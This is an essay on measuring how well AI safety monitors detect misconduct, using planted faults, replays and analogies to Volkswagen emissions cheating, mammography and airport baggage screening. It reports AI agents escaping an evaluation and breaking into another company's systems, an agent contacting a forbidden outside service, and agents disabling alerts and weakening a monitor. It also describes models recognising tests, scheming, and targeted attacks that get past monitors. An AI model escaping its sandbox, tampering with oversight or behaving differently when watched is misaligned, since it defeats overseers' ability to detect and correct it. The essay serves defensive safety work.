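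In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI discovered its agents' probable role on 20 July. When OpenAI later replayed the incident, its monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape.

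Half an hour is much better than a week, but agents can do a lot of damage even in that half hour. The replay works as a regression test, which checks whether an old bug has come back. It is worth keeping because if a later change to the monitoring stopped the alert, OpenAI would find out before a similar attack occurred.

The replay doesn't show how often the monitoring would detect a new kind of escape, because it covered a single incident and everyone already knew what the agents had done. To learn how well the monitoring detects new faults, OpenAI would have to test it on incidents its designers hadn't studied, or ask someone else to plant misconduct without telling the designers what to expect.

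A second incident at OpenAI shows that a system can detect a fault and still fail to respond to it. On 20 September an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot that it should not have been able to reach. The alert worked, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, so OpenAI had to stop it manually.

Replaying transcripts would not have exposed this problem, because such a test ends when the alert fires. A fuller test would plant a harmless event in a disposable training run and check that the run ends, not just that the system sent a command to end it.

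The third case involves Anthropic's classifiers, which block conversations that might help somebody make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, citing the August risk report, that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and converse with Anthropic's models. This affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the log of what the classifiers would have flagged.

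With the log off, a broken safeguard looked the same as one that had detected nothing. Anthropic needed to know whether the classifiers were running on this route. Testing them on a set of dangerous questions wouldn't have shown that, because they may have worked perfectly wherever they ran.

A test signal could probably have shown that on the first day, though this is an inference, since the published accounts don't mention such a test. Anthropic could have programmed the classifiers to block a harmless phrase, similar to the EICAR file, and sent it through the contractors' platform from an ordinary contractor's account. An answer from the model would have shown that blocking was off, and a missing log entry would have shown that logging was off too. Sending the phrase through the route that paying customers use would not have revealed either problem.

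The empty log might also have been a clue. Anthropic later had another Claude model search the old conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high-risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately asked for harmful material. Working classifiers would very likely have recorded some of those. A simple alert after a month without a flag from the platform might have ended the gap in weeks.

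Staff read the other 62 conversations and a random 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Whether the same is true of the rest of the 133 million exchanges depends on how many dangerous conversations the searching model would have missed. Anthropic could have estimated this by planting known dangerous conversations among the exchanges before the search.

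## When the test changes what is being tested

A flipped bit has the same effect whether a stray particle or an experimenter flipped it. Hardware engineers and mutation testers could therefore mostly assume that a system and its detectors behave the same way during a test as they do otherwise. That assumption fails if the system can detect that it is being tested, or if the people operating the detector work differently during the test. Planted faults can also mislead if whoever causes the real faults can learn what the detector misses.

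### Volkswagen's emissions software

According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche equipped certain diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard.

A laboratory test is easy to recognise because the car stands on rollers and follows a set schedule of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel. The laboratory's instruments were accurate, since the exhaust was clean while they measured it. Repeating the test would only have measured the wrong quantity more precisely. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* describes the September 2015 violation notice as covering cars from seven model years.

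Measurements of cars in use exposed the software. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, found increased emissions in 2014. When regulators demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second calibration, or set of engine settings, meant to run only during certification tests.

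Software can't defeat a road test in the same way, because if it turned the emissions controls on fully in ordinary driving, the car would be clean on the road too. But traffic, hills and weather make a road test harder to repeat.

### AI models that recognise evaluations

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their test-recognising software on purpose, but a language model can learn during training to recognise when it is being tested without anyone intending it. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

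In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to serve a real need or to test the system. The score is the probability that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

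Some of this ability may come simply from telling chats apart from agents' work sessions. Chats made up 76% of the evaluation transcripts but only 56% of the real ones, and the rest were work sessions. A model that called every chat a test and every work session real would score 0.60. The models did considerably better, so they must have used other clues too.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. They assume that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. Counting how often models mention a test in their written reasoning gives a lower limit, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned evaluations in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic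 reported that the share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

A model that recognizes a test may behave well because it is being observed, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. To check for such effects, Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, while deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This suggests that ordinary tests make the model look slightly better than it is. But Anthropic has no direct evidence that the method would expose a flaw that a model shows only when it thinks a situation is real, and it did not use the method in its most realistic audits.

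Evaluation awareness also complicates tests of monitors. If an agent recognises a trap and behaves well, the monitor has nothing to flag, so the experimenter learns nothing about the monitor's coverage.

### Why people miss rare targets

Human detectors are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. In a laboratory task reported in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, researchers have since found the effect in searches of baggage images, mammograms and pictures of skin, and in people watching for road hazards.

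When targets are rare, people tend to stop looking sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report one. This usually reduces false alarms, so it is sensible when a miss does little harm, but in cancer screening a miss can be very harmful.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists during their ordinary work. Over nine months, the researchers inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's screening queue, under invented names and patient numbers. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The computer identified an inserted case only when a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on it, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising one before then. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session.

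The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. False alarms were somewhat more common in the laboratory (27% against 20%), though that difference could be due to chance.

A hospital that tested its staff only in the laboratory would have estimated their detection coverage at 88%, but it was 70% for the same cancers in the clinic. Prevalence may not explain the whole gap, because the radiologists also knew that no patient's treatment depended on the laboratory session. But Evans and colleagues point out that this should have made them less careful in the laboratory. The 30% missed in the clinic is not the hospital's usual miss rate, because some of the cancers came from mammograms that radiologists had originally passed as normal.

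A monitor model that reads each transcript separately, with no record of earlier ones, shouldn't have this problem, because nothing it reads depends on how rare misconduct is. The people who review its flags might, though filtering probably helps them by making misconduct less rare in what they see. In the earlier example of a million transcripts, misconduct appeared in one in 10,000 transcripts but in about 15% of the flags left after filtering.

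### False threats in airport baggage

Airports routinely plant faults. Threat image projection (TIP) inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was a projection. If it wasn't, somebody inspects the bag.

TIP measures how well screeners detect threats, but it also makes them see threats much more often. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million projections seen by 728 screeners at a European airport, where the system added a threat to 2.9% of images. If frequent projections make screeners more alert, the measured detection rate is accurate only while the projections continue. If an airport measured its screeners for a month and then switched TIP off, they might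 miss a larger share of threats than the measurement suggested.

Laboratory experiments suggest that planted targets help, within limits. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among Ls when only 10% of displays contained one. The researchers mixed 50 extra displays containing a T into 250 ordinary ones and pointed out the T after each response. This improved detection in the ordinary displays without increasing false alarms. When there were two possible targets, the benefit went mainly to the one planted more often. An airport that planted mostly guns might therefore do little to help screeners detect bombs.

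Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases was no more sensitive than having two people screen each image.

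TIP is also easier than the real task. The airport in the study sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners caught the items in 79% of 1,184 covert tests, a lower rate than for projections. Screeners who found more projections also tended to do better in the covert tests. An airport can therefore use TIP to compare screeners, but it shouldn't expect someone who catches 90% of projections to catch 90% of real bombs.

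One possible reason is that some projections look artificial. A bomb may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found such flaws in about one image in six. Odd angles made threats slightly easier to spot. Without such angles, the airport's miss rate would have been an estimated 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

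Screeners may also come to recognize the test images. The library for each type of X-ray machine held about 1,000 images, showing some 250 objects from four angles each, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. Detection rates rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become better at finding threats or had become familiar with the images.

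### Announced and unannounced drills

Covert tests, which are unannounced drills, can cover parts of the job that TIP doesn't, such as searching bags by hand, and they remind screeners that a threat may be real. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only through TIP may assume a bag is safe once the system shows no projection. Testing people too often in this way can therefore lead them to dismiss real threats.

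Announcing a drill of an alert chain mainly affects the people in the chain. A wrong phone number in the routing program stops the alert whether or not anyone expects it. But an engineer who knows about a drill at 10 a.m. may acknowledge the alert in one minute, and take 20 when an unexpected alert wakes her at 3 a.m. Someone estimating the length of a real outage needs the 20-minute figure, because the drill only shows how quickly she can respond when she is expecting an alert.

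There is little evidence on how much the announcement matters. The mammography study is a rough guide, because the radiologists knew about the laboratory test but not about the individual cases in the clinic. However, the frequency of cancer also differed between the two, so the study can't isolate the effect of the announcement.

An engineer who believes an unannounced drill is real may take drastic action, such as shutting down healthy servers, so someone who knows about the drill has to be ready to step in. Amazon's game days were a compromise. Staff received an early but incomplete warning, which gave them time to repair weaknesses but still left some surprise.

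### Can a monitor recognise a synthetic transcript?

The experiment by Li and colleagues is also relevant to monitors, because the language models in it read transcripts, as monitors do. Claude Opus 4.6, the model Anthropic was using for its monitors in April 2026, scored highest, at 0.89. That monitor could probably tell many synthetic transcripts from real ones if asked.

The monitor might not do so unasked, and its verdicts might not change if it did. The benchmark also compared ordinary evaluations with ordinary use, not invented misconduct with real misconduct. If a monitor did detect that a transcript was artificial, it might flag it as suspicious, which would inflate its detection rate much as a badly placed bomb does in TIP. It might instead pass the transcript as a harmless exercise, which would lower the rate.

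Anthropic has looked at a related worry, that a model acting as a monitor might overlook misconduct by another copy of itself. It found no sign of this in several small investigations, but it describes the scenarios as probably not very realistic, and another model did most of the grading. A more direct test would compare how often the monitor flags real incidents and synthetic versions of the same misconduct. Real incidents are scarce, so the test would have to be small.

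### Faults that adapt to the detector

Dependability engineers distinguish accidental faults, such as a worn-out part or a programmer's slip, from malicious ones, introduced to do harm. The mixture of accidental faults doesn't depend on the detector. A chip, for example, doesn't fail in a particular way because its error-checking circuit can't detect that failure. An average detection rate over a representative mixture is therefore a good guide to the detection rate in service.

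An attacker who knows which kind of fault a detector misses most can use only that kind, so the detector's lowest coverage matters, not its average. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of fault, and a detector catches 99% of the faults in each of nine kinds and 10% in the tenth. Its average coverage is 90.1%, but its coverage against an attacker who knows about the tenth kind is 10%. Planting 10,000 more faults in the same proportions would confirm the average but wouldn't improve protection against that attacker.

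How far coverage falls depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who had to find the weak spot by trial and error would set off an alarm before finding it about nine times in ten. This is a good reason to keep weaknesses secret. Anthropic removed details of its monitors' weaknesses from its public report, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. In tests of those monitors, targeted attacks by a person who had studied them succeeded far more often than generic synthetic transcripts.

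Faults can also adapt without an attacker. If a company penalised a model in training whenever a monitor flagged it, training would tend to remove the misconduct the monitor catches and leave the rest. Anthropic similarly expects that misaligned behaviour surviving training is more likely to be careful or covert.

Agents may even alter the detector itself. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure in October that its agents had done this to an internal monitor during two coding tasks, for reasons the company can't yet explain. A detection rate measured before such a change no longer applies. A regular test signal would reveal the change, provided the agents can't alter the signal or the program that checks for it.

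### Blind tests, replays and outside testers

The mammography study shows that planting faults blind in real work is possible but slow. Measuring a detection rate of about 80% to within five points requires about 250 trials, which would take almost four years at the hospital's pace of 50 planted cancers in nine months. Planting them faster would make cancer noticeably more common in the queue, and even at this pace, about 70% of the cancers there were planted.

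Companies could insert synthetic transcripts into a monitor's traffic much faster, as long as someone removed them before anyone acted on them. But this tests only the monitor and the reviewers. It can't show whether an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, because an inserted transcript involves no running agent.

Records of real use avoid that problem, since the agent was doing real work when it produced them. They are Anthropic's main safeguard against evaluation awareness. But everyday work is less varied and less hostile than a deliberate test, so it may never trigger behaviour that appears only in extreme situations. The company still relies on audits for those situations. It has tried to make the audits more realistic with working tools, copies of its own code and recordings of real sessions, but it hasn't measured how much this helps.

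In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed another approach, which is to take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have a new model write its own. This shows what the new model would do in a real situation. Li and colleagues found that even when they replaced the last nine messages, how test-like a conversation seemed still depended on which model had produced the original. They recommend starting with conversations from models in the same family as the new one, but a company testing a new kind of model may not have any.

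Outside testers don't share the designers' assumptions and have less reason to hope for a good result, but they don't necessarily find more. METR's tester discovered several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitors, but none as severe as those the company already knew about. The tester may have missed worse ones.

Independence wasn't enough in the Volkswagen case either. An outsider running the standard laboratory test would have got the same clean result as everyone else. The West Virginia researchers succeeded because they measured emissions on the road, which they could do without Volkswagen's help. But outsiders can test an AI company's internal monitors on real traffic only if the company gives them access.
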